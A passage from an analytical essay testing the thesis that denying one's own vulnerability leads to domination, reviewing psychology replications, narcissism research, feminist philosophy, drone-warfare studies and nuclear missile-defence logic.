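Defenders of the theory reasonably objected that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, when praise of America may have meant something unusual to students. At least one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study at such a time. Klein and colleagues accept that politics might explain their result. Other researchers then analysed the same data in many ways, for example by varying which participants they counted. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most of these analyses also counted against the effect.

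Trump's election can't explain the failures elsewhere. *Defending one's worldviews under mortality salience* describes three further studies, the largest with 1,356 people. Their combined effect was 0.09 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Treger, Benau and Timko report another set of failures in *Not so terrifying after all*.

Experiments on violence do not support the link any better. *Does the Awareness of Mortality Shape People's Openness to Violence and Conflict* describes three experiments in Australia, two with university students and one with young Jewish people. Thinking about death did not make any group more favourable to extremist violence. The Jewish participants did become more supportive of policies to fight extremists in Iraq and Syria. Golec de Zavala's explanation would predict this, but one positive result among several negative ones may be due to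 chance.

The questions about death do seem to make people think about it. In Rife and colleagues' *Registered Replication Report* (2025), 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and found that such questions brought thoughts of death closer to mind, more strongly when there was no delay. Other laboratories have trouble finding the next step, where people protect themselves from these thoughts by turning on outsiders.

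*Managing the Terror of Publication Bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed between 643 and 825 experiments, depending on the analysis, and tried to correct for journals' tendency to publish successes and ignore failures. The correction methods gave different results, but the review concluded that some of the experiments had probably found something real and that many individual results may be spurious. It advises anyone planning a new experiment to expect a correlation of about .18, which would mean that thinking about death explains roughly 3% of the variation in people's answers, compared with the 55% that Landau and colleagues had reported.

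The typical experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. According to Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critical commentary on the review, past studies averaged about 28 people per group. With two groups of that size, a researcher would detect a correlation of .18 only about a quarter of the time. If nearly all the published experiments succeeded, many failures must have gone unreported, or researchers must have kept adjusting their analyses until they found an effect.

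Replication Index draws a harsher conclusion than Chen and colleagues. After correcting for selective publication, it finds that the average effect is close to zero and that chance could account for nearly all the published successes. It excepts 15 results as too strong to be explained by chance or selective reporting, though it warns that errors can also produce very strong results. The first Bush experiment was about as strong as these, so it is well worth repeating with a large sample and a current leader, but it is weak evidence until then.

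Even a successful repetition of these experiments would not show that denial causes hostility, because the researchers remind people of death and then measure hostility without checking whether anyone was denying anything. Landau and colleagues measured their students' moods and found no sign of fear in those who had written about death. They take this as support for the theory, which says that the defences work before people feel any terror, but a critic could equally say that the students had nothing to defend against.

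*Vulnerability and vigilance* (2009) reports the experiments closest to the thesis, three studies of Israelis facing tension with Iran or with Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon. In one study, after thinking about death, some participants considered what a conflict with Iran would mean for them personally, while others thought only about the text they had just read. Across the studies, thinking about death increased support for violence when the enemy's language was becoming more threatening and when people had a low sense of their own vulnerability. For people who had lived through war, however, whether thinking about death increased support for violence depended on what the enemy was saying.

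This is what Butler would expect, and it agrees with the American survey, in which anxiety reduced support for war. A simpler explanation is that a woman who has just imagined a missile hitting her street has a good reason to prefer peace. She may have been no more in denial beforehand than anyone else. The experiments also belong to a line of research that has replicated poorly, so they need a much larger replication before anyone relies on them.

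### Men who have something to prove

Other experiments threaten people's status instead of their lives. In *Overdoing Gender* (2013), the sociologist Robb Willer and colleagues gave men and women a test and told a randomly chosen group that their answers were typical of the other sex. Women did not react, but men who were told they were feminine expressed more support for war, more hostility to homosexuality and more interest in buying an SUV. In a second experiment, such men also expressed more support for hierarchies in which some groups dominate others, and a stronger desire to rise within them.

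The second result matters because it is about domination, while most of the research in this area is about aggression or war. It also fits Plumwood's idea that the master classes weakness and femininity together as inferior and himself as superior. If someone tells him that he is weak or feminine, he has to show that he isn't.

But a man told he is feminine learns nothing about how easily he could be hurt. He may be protecting his reputation, as David did when he sounded certain in meetings, and he could do that while knowing that he will die. So the experiments are evidence about the *ideal* of invulnerability that men are supposed to live up to, and only indirectly about the fantasy. Willer and colleagues also surveyed a larger and more varied group of men, and found that those who thought social change was threatening men's status were more in favour of war and of male superiority. The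 survey makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to students, but it can't show which attitude came first. Like the death experiments, these studies were done before most psychologists registered their predictions in advance, so they deserve some of the same caution.

### Grand but easily insulted

The largest body of evidence concerns narcissism, the feeling that one is superior and deserves special treatment. In *The Link Between Narcissism and Aggression* (2021), Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman combined 437 studies, with 123,043 participants in total. Narcissism had a correlation of .26 with aggression and .23 with violence. The first figure means that narcissism accounts for about 7% of the differences in how aggressive people are, which is modest but respectable for a personality trait. The link held for men and women, across ages, and for students and non-students.

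The link was also stronger when someone had provoked the participants, with a correlation of .29 compared with .12 without provocation. This resembles the third and fourth steps of the argument, in which people with a flattering picture of themselves defend it when something challenges it. A narcissist is fairly harmless to a colleague who praises his report, but he may try to ruin her if she finds a mistake in it.

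However, narcissism is different from believing that one is beyond harm. Questionnaires mostly measure whether people think they are special, enjoy authority or expect favours. Kjærvik and Bushman also found a link between aggression and "vulnerable" narcissism, in which people are touchy, ashamed and quick to feel wounded. Such people hardly feel invulnerable. Both they and more boastful narcissists need others to confirm their importance, like the husband in Benjamin's theory who demands praise from his wife.

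The closest match to what Butler wrote about nations is *collective narcissism*, a belief that one's group is exceptional and that others don't recognise it properly. *Collective Narcissism and Its Social Consequences* (2009), by Agnieszka Golec de Zavala and colleagues, introduced the idea and reported five studies. People who scored high on collective narcissism thought highly of their own group but believed that others did not. They were more in favour of military aggression, even after the researchers allowed for authoritarianism and blind patriotism. They also saw more threats and insults from other groups, which helped explain their aggressiveness.

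This is closer to the America that Butler describes in *Frames of War*, which sees itself as both great and wronged, than to one that believes it is invulnerable. A collective narcissist might talk constantly about how exposed his country is, but he can't accept that it might be ordinary or that its enemies might have a grievance.

Golec de Zavala and colleagues have since tried to reduce this hostility. In *Mindful-Gratitude Practice Reduces Prejudice at High Levels of Collective Narcissism* (2024), they had people practise noticing what they were grateful for, and those high in collective narcissism became less prejudiced. Being grateful means accepting that others have given you something, so the result lends some support to the theory that hostility comes from denying dependence. But gratitude may just put people in a kinder mood, and less prejudiced answers on a questionnaire don't show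 that people would refuse to support a war.

### What a fair test would need

Of the three attitudes in this research, insecure grandiosity best supports the thesis. Hundreds of studies link it with aggression, and the link is stronger when someone challenges the person's high opinion of himself. Felt threat predicts support for war well, but it involves seeing vulnerability, not denying it. Calm confidence is harder to judge because some people are calm for good reasons. Feeling secure is probably not a problem in itself, as Patrick Hill's well-adjusted adolescents suggest.

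The evidence so far suggests a person who thinks very highly of himself and isn't sure that others agree. The narcissism researchers didn't ask whether he also denies that he can be hurt or that he depends on anyone.

A fair test would need to measure denial separately from narcissism, fear and anger. Managers would be good participants because they have power over people they rely on. Researchers could ask each manager how much of last year's success was due to the team, and compare the answer with colleagues' estimates. A large gap might only reflect ignorance, so the researchers would also need evidence that the manager knew how much the team contributed. One sign might be a refusal to let two key people take holidays in the same week.

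Half the managers, chosen at random, would then read a report showing how badly their results would suffer if those two people left. The others would read a report about office rents. Afterwards, each manager would play a game for real money with a stranger who did a task for them and could quit at any time. For a small fee, the manager could take away the stranger's right to quit. Doing so would be profitable in some rounds and gain the manager nothing in others.

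Someone like Ruth would pay when it was profitable and otherwise keep her money. The thesis predicts that someone like Frank, having just read how much he depends on his staff, would also pay in the rounds where he had nothing to gain. Researchers would need at least 200 people in each group, as Chen and colleagues suggest for experiments on death. They would probably need many more, because the thesis is about whether the report affects one sort of manager more than another, and such differences are hard to detect.

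A game played for an afternoon involves at most mild and brief domination. A useful follow-up would track the same managers for a year and count how many of their staff asked for a transfer and how many of those requests the managers blocked.

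## Does admitting vulnerability make people less violent?

Even if denying vulnerability makes some people violent, admitting it wouldn't necessarily make them peaceful, just as drinking causes car crashes but many sober people crash too. Butler and Gilson still hope that people who acknowledge their own vulnerability will be slower to hurt others, and critics have often attacked them for it.

Part of the difficulty is that "admitting vulnerability" can mean several things. Last winter a man with a knife robbed Henry, who keeps a corner shop. Henry might react in four ways:

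- He might *feel* vulnerable. He sleeps badly and jumps when the shop bell rings.
- He might *claim* to be vulnerable. He tells the council that his street needs more police.
- He might *accept* that he is vulnerable. He fits a better lock, knowing that no lock can rule out another robbery.
- He might *recognise* that others are vulnerable. It occurs to him that the teenagers who hang around outside are easy to hurt too, and that some of them are afraid of him.

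Henry could do any of these without the others. He could claim to be vulnerable without feeling it, to get a grant for a new shutter. He could feel vulnerable but refuse to accept it, and keep buying gadgets in the hope that one will make him safe for good. Or he could accept that he will never be quite safe and still not think about the teenagers at all.

### Seeing how easily someone could be hurt

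A burglar who picks the house of an old woman living alone has recognised her vulnerability. Butler, citing Hegel and Klein, admits in *Frames of War* that such recognition can even make people more violent.

In Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two people meet, and each wants the other to acknowledge him as free. Each tries to prove that he is more than a living body by risking his own life and trying to kill the other. But a dead man can't acknowledge anyone, so the winner spares the loser out of need rather than pity, and makes him a slave. If Hegel is right, seeing that someone can be killed may lead to domination even when it doesn't lead to killing.

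Klein is more encouraging. She thought that infants attack their mothers in imagination, but that a child eventually realises the mother he hates is also the one he loves. He then fears that he has harmed her and wants to make it up to her. Discovering that she can be hurt makes him kind to her, but a similar discovery about a stranger, whom he has never loved, may not have the same effect.

Gilson gives a more recent example in *Thinking Through Vulnerability*. In the summers of 2018 and 2019, American news media showed migrant children whom the authorities had taken from their families and held near the Mexican border, some of them sleeping on cement floors behind chain-link fences. The children were plainly helpless, but Gilson thinks officials treated their helplessness as an opportunity to hurt them further. Some members of the Trump administration had defended separating families as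 a deterrent, which could work only if separation was painful.

The same pictures horrified many other people, and after a public outcry Trump signed an order in June 2018 to stop separating families. Butler says the photographs from Abu Ghraib similarly turned many people against the war in Iraq, although no photograph can stop a bomb. The officials and the protesters both saw that the children could be hurt, but they disagreed about how much this mattered compared with keeping migrants out.

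Butler distinguishes "apprehension", which is noticing that a life is precarious, from "recognition", a stronger term for people acknowledging one another under shared norms. Butler doesn't rely on apprehension alone, and asks what it would take for people who notice how precarious lives are in war to also oppose the loss of those lives. Part of Butler's answer is that recognition should take the form of policies on shelter, work, food, medical care and legal status. For example, a refugee with a residence permit is safer than one who depends on the sympathy of each official he meets.

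### From a fact to a duty

The philosopher Ann Murphy thinks the argument for nonviolence fails at an earlier point. According to Gilson's review of her book *Violence and the Philosophical Imaginary* (2012), Murphy holds that no particular ethics or politics follows from the bare fact that people can be hurt. She adds that people who feel vulnerable often retaliate, and that the idea of vulnerability may be too abstract to offer guidance because it applies to everyone. She finds the same lack of guidance in the work of philosophers who start from touch and how it exposes us to one another.

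Wearing (2022) asks why recognising our vulnerability should lead us to oppose violence or an unequal distribution of danger. A landlord could agree with everything Butler says about human interdependence and still evict a family without contradicting himself, though he might be callous.

Gilson answers the point about retaliation by distinguishing two ways of attending to vulnerability. On the night after the robbery, Henry thinks about nothing else, but only because he wants the feeling to stop. If he buys a gun the next morning, he has spent little time with the feeling before acting to end it. Gilson wants people to tolerate the feeling long enough to see that they could respond without violence.

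This is sensible advice, but its failures could easily be explained away. If Henry thinks it over for a month and then buys the gun, a defender of Gilson might say that he can't have been attending properly. Gilson avoids this by granting in a footnote that attending to one's vulnerability won't necessarily prevent violence. She then claims only that a pause gives people a chance to choose differently, which is plausible but much weaker than claiming that they will avoid violence.

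She also agrees with Murphy that nobody can deduce a duty from the fact that people are vulnerable, but she doesn't think this matters much. She thinks philosophers should worry less about proving moral principles and more about the conditions in which people come to act well. She argues that vulnerability is the basis of any ethics, because beings that nothing could hurt would not need ethics. In *Thinking Through Vulnerability* she calls the objection that no ethics follows from vulnerability "misguided" and says it misreads Butler in particular.

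Gilson is right that ethics would be pointless without vulnerability, but we can't infer from this what ethics should require. The rules of boxing allow punching, even though they too would be pointless if boxers couldn't be hurt.

The argument lacks a premise about equality. If the harm done to an Afghan villager matters as much as the harm done to a New Yorker, the villager's vulnerability is a strong reason not to bomb his village. But someone who doesn't think the villager matters can accept every fact about his body and still order the raid. Butler does call for a "more inclusive and egalitarian way of recognizing precariousness", but this is a moral demand that a reader has to accept in addition to the facts about bodies.

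Petherbridge (2016) complains that many writers still associate vulnerability with violence and death, and don't provide the moral theory they would need to use it as a basis for criticism. She tries to supply one by combining a theory of power with the theory of recognition, according to which people need acknowledgement from others to develop a secure sense of themselves. Such a theory could help to separate objectionable kinds of vulnerability from harmless ones. For example, a wife's exposure to her husband's contempt wears her down, while a pupil's exposure to her teacher's corrections helps her grow.

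The philosopher Kelly Oliver distrusts recognition because, in practice, it comes from the groups and institutions that withheld it (*Rethinking Response Ethics*, 2018). An asylum seeker, for example, has to ask for recognition from the state that shut him out. Oliver would rather base ethics on how we respond to others. Petherbridge could reply that the asylum seeker needs some theory of recognition to explain what the state owed him all along. Butler, who shares part of Oliver's worry, wants to question the norms that decide who counts as a person, not just admit more people under them.

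### Boats in a flood

The political scientist Alyson Cole fears that theories of universal vulnerability make inequality harder to see and blur the difference between people who could be injured and people who already have been. In a flood, a fire brigade needs to know where to send its boats, and it doesn't help to hear that everyone in town could drown. One of Cole's own examples is the Black Lives Matter movement. Someone who answers its slogan with "all lives matter" says something true but changes the subject from the people the police have killed.

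Cole also thinks that theorists of vulnerability are too eager to avoid the word "victim", as though being one were shameful. A woman whose husband has broken her arm may well prefer "victim" to "vulnerable", because "victim" implies that somebody did it to her.

Oliver also complains that the concept of vulnerability levels out differences in how vulnerable people are. She adds that vulnerability can't be what makes us human, since it isn't exclusive to humans. Butler would agree about animals, but answers the first complaint in *Frames of War*, arguing that left-wing politics should start from the unequal distribution of precarity, not from the condition everyone shares. Safer people still have a reason to help pay for protection because they share the danger, but that protection should go where the danger is greatest. Even so, Cole is right that theorists have said little about how a society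 gets from acknowledging vulnerability to correcting a particular injustice.

The political theorist Bonnie Honig criticizes the focus on mourning. She calls the belief that people are united by suffering and death, rather than by reason, "mortalist humanism". Its adherents' favourite heroine is Sophocles' Antigone, who buries her brother although King Creon has forbidden it. Honig objects that readers have treated Antigone as only a mourner, when she was also the king's political opponent. She worries that people who grieve over what governments do will end up lamenting politics itself instead of trying to take power away from those who abuse it. For example, a town might hold a vigil every year for a man who died in a police cell but never remove the police chief.

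Butler (2020), in *The Force of Nonviolence*, gives an example that partly answers Honig. Ni Una Menos ("not one woman less") is a movement against the killing of women that has mobilised more than a million women, mostly in Latin America. It mourns the dead, but it also organises in schools, churches and unions. Butler complains that newspapers sensationalise these murders, so each one shocks readers only briefly before the next, and says that horror needs to be linked with analysis and with a movement that can focus people's rage. This leaves Honig little to disagree with, although the example relies more on organising than on mourning.

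The critics don't mention that, in the same example, many women already know they are vulnerable, and this knowledge helps to keep men in charge. Butler says that men kill nearly 3,000 women a year in Latin America because they are women, and that police and courts often refuse to act. Many women therefore live with the message "subordinate or die". A violent husband might become less dangerous if he admitted how much he depends on his wife, but she needs somewhere to go and a court that will listen to her.

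### When the powerful say they are vulnerable

Powerful people also claim to be vulnerable. According to LSE Review of Books (2017), Butler has described how men call themselves a "vulnerable population" to make anti-feminist politics look legitimate. Gilson's *Thinking Through Vulnerability* discusses research by the feminist scholar Katie Oliviero on American campaigns against immigration, abortion and same-sex marriage. Oliviero found that conservative activists often depict dominant groups and institutions as under threat. The activists use shocking images of suffering bodies, which make the danger look too obvious to discuss, and call on the state to protect the victims. The resulting policies, such as border walls and deportations, put less powerful people in more danger. Oliviero notes that progressives also rely heavily on appeals for state protection.

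Gilson's main example is migration. Conservatives often describe citizens as vulnerable to migrants, who they say threaten the country's safety and prosperity. Progressives describe the migrants as vulnerable, because they are fleeing war, repression or ruined land and have an uncertain legal status when they arrive. Walter observes in *Vulnerable People or Vulnerable Borders?* that the European Union describes both refugee women and its own external borders as vulnerable.

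The word "vulnerability" can't settle this disagreement. Gilson suggests asking of each claim who is vulnerable, to what, how likely the harm is, and which institutions made them vulnerable. Suppose a coastal town has to house 300 asylum seekers. Irene, who has waited six years for a council flat, fears she will now wait even longer. Her neighbour, who owns his house, fears the newcomers will destroy the town's way of life. Yusuf, one of the 300, fears the government will send him back to the militia that killed his brother.

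Irene's claim may be quite reasonable, and the council can check it by looking at how it allocates flats. Her neighbour's claim is much harder to check, because he hasn't said what would count as destroying a way of life. Yusuf has the most to lose, since deporting him might get him killed. Deporting him also might not shorten Irene's wait at all, if the council was never going to give him a flat. Building more flats would help her without hurting him, so they are rivals only if nobody builds any.

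Gilson questions how much such analysis can achieve. After describing the detained children, she wonders whether political debate should abandon the language of vulnerability altogether, because people use it so inconsistently that the most urgent claims are less and less likely to be heard.

Rao (2021), in *The Terror of Invulnerability*, also examines the gap between being vulnerable and feeling vulnerable. He asks how large majorities can feel vulnerable to minorities, and how nuclear-armed states can feel that crude rockets from an occupied people threaten their existence. Some of these feelings may really be resentment, but Rao doubts that pointing out the gap would change how anyone feels. He also gives a reason to take some of them seriously. A superpower with interests all over the world can be attacked in many more places than a country without such interests. Rao would like powerful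 people to feel their actual dependence on those whose claims they reject.

### Israel, Iran and self-defence

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile bases and military commanders. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the aim was to roll back a threat to "Israel's very survival". He warned that Iran might be able to build a nuclear weapon within months and was preparing to make thousands more ballistic missiles. The war lasted twelve days and killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

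Israel was much stronger than Iran. Its aircraft flew over Tehran with little opposition, and most experts believe it has nuclear weapons. But Iran posed a more serious threat than crude rockets. Its leaders had called for Israel's disappearance for decades, and it had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024. It had also enriched uranium well beyond what a power station needs. However, American intelligence officials had told Congress in March 2025 that they did not think Iran was building a bomb, and Iran was still negotiating with the United States when Israel attacked.

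Whether Israel was justified depends on how close Iran was to a weapon, whether it would have used one, and whether negotiations could have stopped it, not on how vulnerable Netanyahu felt. The law of self-defence raises similar questions. The United Nations Charter allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack, and many lawyers think this covers an imminent attack. Far fewer think it covers a danger that might arise in a year, which is why the American strategy of 2002 was so controversial.

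Netanyahu also told Iranians that Israel's fight was with their rulers, not with them. This distinguished, at least in words, ordinary Iranians from the people who threaten Israel, but Israeli bombs still killed several hundred civilians.

Self-defence is often compatible with accepting vulnerability, and sometimes depends on it. If the robber comes back and lunges at Henry with the knife, Henry might hit him with a stool because he knows the knife could kill him. Ukrainians who took up arms when Russia invaded in 2022 did not have to believe they were invulnerable, and many expected to lose. A theory that treated all force as a flight from vulnerability would be of no use to them. Gilson's idea of a security that isn't opposed to vulnerability allows for this kind of defence.

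Self-defence has limits, though, and people who can't accept their vulnerability may find them hard to respect. Henry is allowed to hit the robber until he drops the knife, but not to go to the man's house the next day and break his legs so that he can never rob anyone again. The second attack would make Henry a little safer, so someone who insists on complete safety can always find a reason for it.

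### Butler's later position

In the postscript to *The Force of Nonviolence*, Butler accepts much of what the critics had said, and writes that "neither vulnerability nor care can serve as the basis of a politics". One reason is that people in a vulnerable condition may also be angry, persistent and busy resisting it, and a theory that isolates their vulnerability overlooks this.

Another reason, according to Butler, is that if feminists base their politics on a natural disposition to care, they leave out their own aggression or project it onto others. Someone who is sure she is gentle may decide that only her opponents are aggressive, much as Frank mistakenly decided that neediness belonged to his pickers.

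Butler also warns against turning "the vulnerable" into a class of people. Authorities that set out to protect such a class gain power over it, and police forces can expand their powers in the name of protecting the public. The label also makes people sound helpless. Butler's counterexamples include refugees in the German city of Würzburg who sewed their mouths shut in 2012 because the government would not respond to them. In 2013, after the Turkish government had banned assemblies, the performance artist Erdem Gündüz stood still and silent in Istanbul's Taksim Square. Hundreds of others joined him, each keeping the required distance from the next. Butler says that migrants who demand papers demonstrate with their vulnerability rather than overcome it.

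According to Gilson, Ferrarese doubts that this kind of protest can achieve much. Ferrarese asks why showing that bodies are vulnerable should persuade a majority to change a law when everybody already knows it. Gilson thinks Oliviero's research refutes her, because the conservative campaigns show how strongly pictures of suffering bodies can affect politics. This is a good reply to Ferrarese, but it gives Butler little support, since the pictures worked just as well for conservatives.

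By 2025 Butler had become more doubtful about persuasion as well. In the interview *Transforming the World and Cultivating Non-violence as the Only Possible Future* (Museo Reina Sofía, 2025), they said they had always regarded language and reason as the best tools available, but that reason and empathy do not always work. Some people think empathy is a weakness and that they must defend their own nation or race at others' expense. Butler wants the left to offer these people an attractive picture of a shared world. Butler also rejects the idea that nonviolent people shouldn't be angry. In Butler's view, injustice ought to make people angry, but they have to shape their anger so it doesn't turn into revenge.

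### Which of the four does the thesis need?

If the thesis is right that disavowing vulnerability leads people to dominate, accepting vulnerability should make them less inclined to do so.

Feeling vulnerable is not enough to make people less violent, because they may fight, hide or submit. In the American surveys after 11 September, anxious people were less in favour of war, whereas angry people wanted tougher policies. Claiming to be vulnerable is even weaker evidence that someone will be less violent. Netanyahu, Irene and a man who wants a grant for a shutter can all make that claim, and it may be cynical or false.

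Accepting vulnerability removes only one motive for violence. Henry no longer has to prove that he is invulnerable, but he might still hurt someone out of greed or revenge. Ruth, for example, had accepted that she depended on her pickers but still kept their passports.

Accepting their own vulnerability makes people nonviolent only if they also recognise that others are vulnerable and believe that others' injuries matter as much as their own. Acceptance may make the recognition easier, as Gilson thinks, because someone who isn't busy denying his own fear is better able to notice other people's. But the belief in equality has to come from elsewhere, such as a religion, an upbringing or a political movement.

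The thesis still predicts a difference among people who have a good reason to use force. Those who accept their vulnerability may defend themselves as hard as anyone else, but they should be more willing to stop once the danger has fallen to a level they could live with. Those who can't accept their vulnerability should keep finding new dangers to remove.

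## Are states more willing to use force when they are harder to hurt?

Butler accused the United States of imagining that it was beyond harm. But a government can also buy real protection, for example by replacing pilots with drones. Anna, the driver with the reinforced car, might drive faster than she would in an old one because she has less to lose in a crash. She would be right about her own safety, but cyclists would be in more danger. If governments behave like Anna, protection could make them more willing to use force even if they know they can still be hurt, which would be a simpler explanation than Butler's.

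### Killing from a safe distance

The pilot of an armed drone controls it by satellite, often from another continent. In SLDinfo's *Let's Not Limit Our Asymmetric Advantage* (2013), the retired US Air Force general David Deptula argued that such aircraft let the United States "project power without projecting vulnerability". He later told a conference, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, that drones allow more ethical oversight than any other way of using force. In his view, enemies who could not stop the drones were using propaganda to get Americans to restrict them.

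In *A Theory of the Drone*, the French philosopher Chamayou (2015) argues that any attempt to become invulnerable creates a new vulnerability. He starts from myths such as that of Achilles, whose mother, Thetis, dipped him in a river to make him invulnerable but held him by the heel, which stayed dry and became his weak point. Drones have weaknesses too. Iraqi insurgents used $26 software to watch the video that American drones were sending back, and in a 2012 test, University of Texas researchers fed a drone false GPS signals and sent it diving towards the ground. More seriously, Chamayou thinks that enemies who can't reach a country's soldiers will attack its civilians.

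This is plausible, and it resembles Gilson's point that some people's security can leave others more exposed. But al-Qaeda killed thousands of American civilians before the United States first fired a missile from a drone in war, so terrorists evidently have other reasons to choose civilians. Protection also doesn't always create a weak point elsewhere. A helmet, for example, doesn't make a soldier's chest more vulnerable. And Deptula knew the drones' weaknesses. Chamayou himself quotes him admitting that, without control of the air, most of them would "start falling from the sky like rain".

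The American legal scholar Paul Kahn raised a different problem, which he called the paradox of riskless warfare. Suppose Julia flies a drone from a base in Nevada and sees an enemy conscript asleep in a trench. If she were in the opposite trench, she could say that he would kill her if she didn't kill him, but she can't say that in Nevada. According to Simpson (2015), Kahn argues that the usual justification for killing enemy soldiers no longer applies when they pose no threat, and that the stronger side then has to behave more like a police force.

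Julia could answer that the conscript threatens other people, such as the villagers he will shell in the morning. That is a good answer, but she would need to know something about him, and American drone crews have often known very little about the people they targeted. Chamayou describes "signature strikes", in which the United States attacked unidentified people because they behaved like militants. It would be hard to defend a police force that shot people for looking like a gang. In March 2011, one signature strike killed between 19 and 30 civilians who had gathered in Datta Khel, Pakistan, to settle a local dispute.

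The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends drones with what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, a commander who orders someone to do something good should not expose that person to deadly risks that don't help get it done. For example, a fire chief would be wrong to send a firefighter into a burning house if he had a robot that could search it just as well. Strawser also thinks drones could be a great moral improvement on earlier bombing, but Chamayou dismisses the comparison as misleading, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 12*. Whether drones are an improvement depends on what they replace. A drone kills fewer bystanders than a fleet of bombers, but perhaps more than a patrol that could have arrested the target.

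Strawser's principle applies only to justified missions, and only if everything else is equal. The second condition would not be met if drones led governments to start wars they would otherwise have avoided.

### Do drones make war more popular?

The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps think states are more willing to use force when they are harder to hurt. They describe drones as a moral hazard, a situation in which people take more risks because someone else would suffer the harm. A president who sends drones instead of soldiers doesn't have to explain soldiers' deaths to voters.

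Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested whether Americans would support more wars if drones did the fighting. They recruited over 3,000 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each an invented news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The story had 12 versions, each read by about 300 people. The versions varied the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the aim, which was to fight terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state for threatening oil shipments, or save a government from its internal enemies.

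People who read about a drone attack supported it more than people who read about an attack by ground troops, whatever the aim. Support was also higher for drones than for piloted aircraft, except when the aim was to stop mass killings. This exception counts somewhat against the hope of the journalist Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu that drones will make governments more willing to stop atrocities.

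The differences were small. Average answers fell between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve" for all three means of attack. Replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as the gap in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones might create majority support for a war in a closely divided country but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

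Even this modest effect may not come from the drones alone. The drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk, while the stories about ground troops didn't mention danger. Some readers may also have thought that drones were more accurate.

A more basic limit of the experiment, for Butler's purposes, is that the readers were at home on their computers and none of the stories made them any safer. They were deciding whether to risk other Americans' lives, so a reader could prefer drones because she cared about soldiers and knew how easily they die. She might still care too little about Yemenis, but the experiment gives no reason to think she felt invulnerable.

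### Losing a machine

Drones may make a country more willing to attack but less willing to retaliate when one is shot down. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) begins with these two incidents and then describes a more controlled comparison. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them half an hour to respond to a crisis in which a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. He told four teams that the aircraft was a drone and the other three that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

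None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, but all three that lost a crew did. The teams that lost a drone mostly proposed diplomatic protests, extra patrols or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one of them agreed, referring to the type of drone. On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three teams that lost a crew also decided to send forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies.

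Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is less likely to be a fluke than that number suggests. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whatever they heard, there was a 1 in 35 chance that only those three would be given the story about the crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 military officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. But the players were not elected politicians, and Katunia couldn't hit back. Another of his wargames suggested that governments may be more willing to shoot down drones because they expect little retaliation.

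Lin-Greenberg has since drawn these findings together in a book. In a talk described by Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he argued that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. That may be good for two powerful states that want to avoid war with each other, but it is less comforting for people in Datta Khel. They had no drones or air force, so the risk of escalation did little to restrain the United States.

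The wargames fit an explanation based on losses better than one based on a damaged sense of invulnerability. Players who could not bear for the United States to look vulnerable should have been furious about the drone too, since Katunia had defied the country just as openly. Some players worried that doing nothing would make the United States look weak, but they thought a protest or a show of force would be enough. They wanted much harsher measures when Americans had died.

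### Why a shield can look like a threat

Missile defence is meant to protect a country's whole population, not just its soldiers. But many nuclear strategists have thought that both sides were safer when neither could protect itself.

Suppose two hostile states, Arden and Bray, have 100 nuclear missiles each. Whichever strikes first can destroy 90 of the other's missiles on the ground. The victim would still have ten left, enough to destroy ten cities, so neither side attacks. Arden then builds a shield that can stop ten missiles. If Bray fired all its missiles at Arden's cities, the shield would hardly help, because 90 would get through. But if Arden struck first, Bray would have only ten missiles left, and the shield could stop them all.

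Arden's shield is therefore much more useful if Arden attacks first than if it waits to be attacked. Arden may have built it purely out of fear, but Bray can't be sure of that. Bray could build ten more missiles, so that 20 would survive an attack and ten would get past the shield. Arden might then enlarge the shield. In a crisis, Bray's generals would be tempted to fire before they lost their missiles. Both countries could end up in more danger. Some writers now see the same problem in the rivalry between AI powers.

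The US defence secretary Robert McNamara made this case to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967. Kosygin indignantly replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. But five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned both from defending their whole territory. It allowed each country two small defended areas, which they reduced to one in 1974. The idea was that a country confident it could retaliate would have less reason to build more missiles or to fire them early.

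The treaty is a rare example of two powerful states formally agreeing to remain vulnerable to each other. It partly resembles what Butler recommends, but both governments accepted their own vulnerability only while threatening to kill millions of people on the other side. The treaty also deliberately left most people in both countries unprotected, whereas Butler wants to protect vulnerable bodies without trying to eradicate their vulnerability.

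The Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, but it is hard to know how much mutual vulnerability contributed to this, because luck also played a part. Lin-Greenberg recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow and nearly provoked American air strikes. Even when the fear of retaliation deters a government, it may not stop an officer who misunderstands his orders.

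The two superpowers avoided fighting each other openly on a large scale, while the United States fought in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. We would expect this pattern if states are more willing to use force against countries that can't hurt them badly in return. The pattern doesn't prove that they are, since both governments also had political reasons for these wars. The Vietnamese and the Afghans also turned out to be able to hurt them a good deal.

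### Golden Dome

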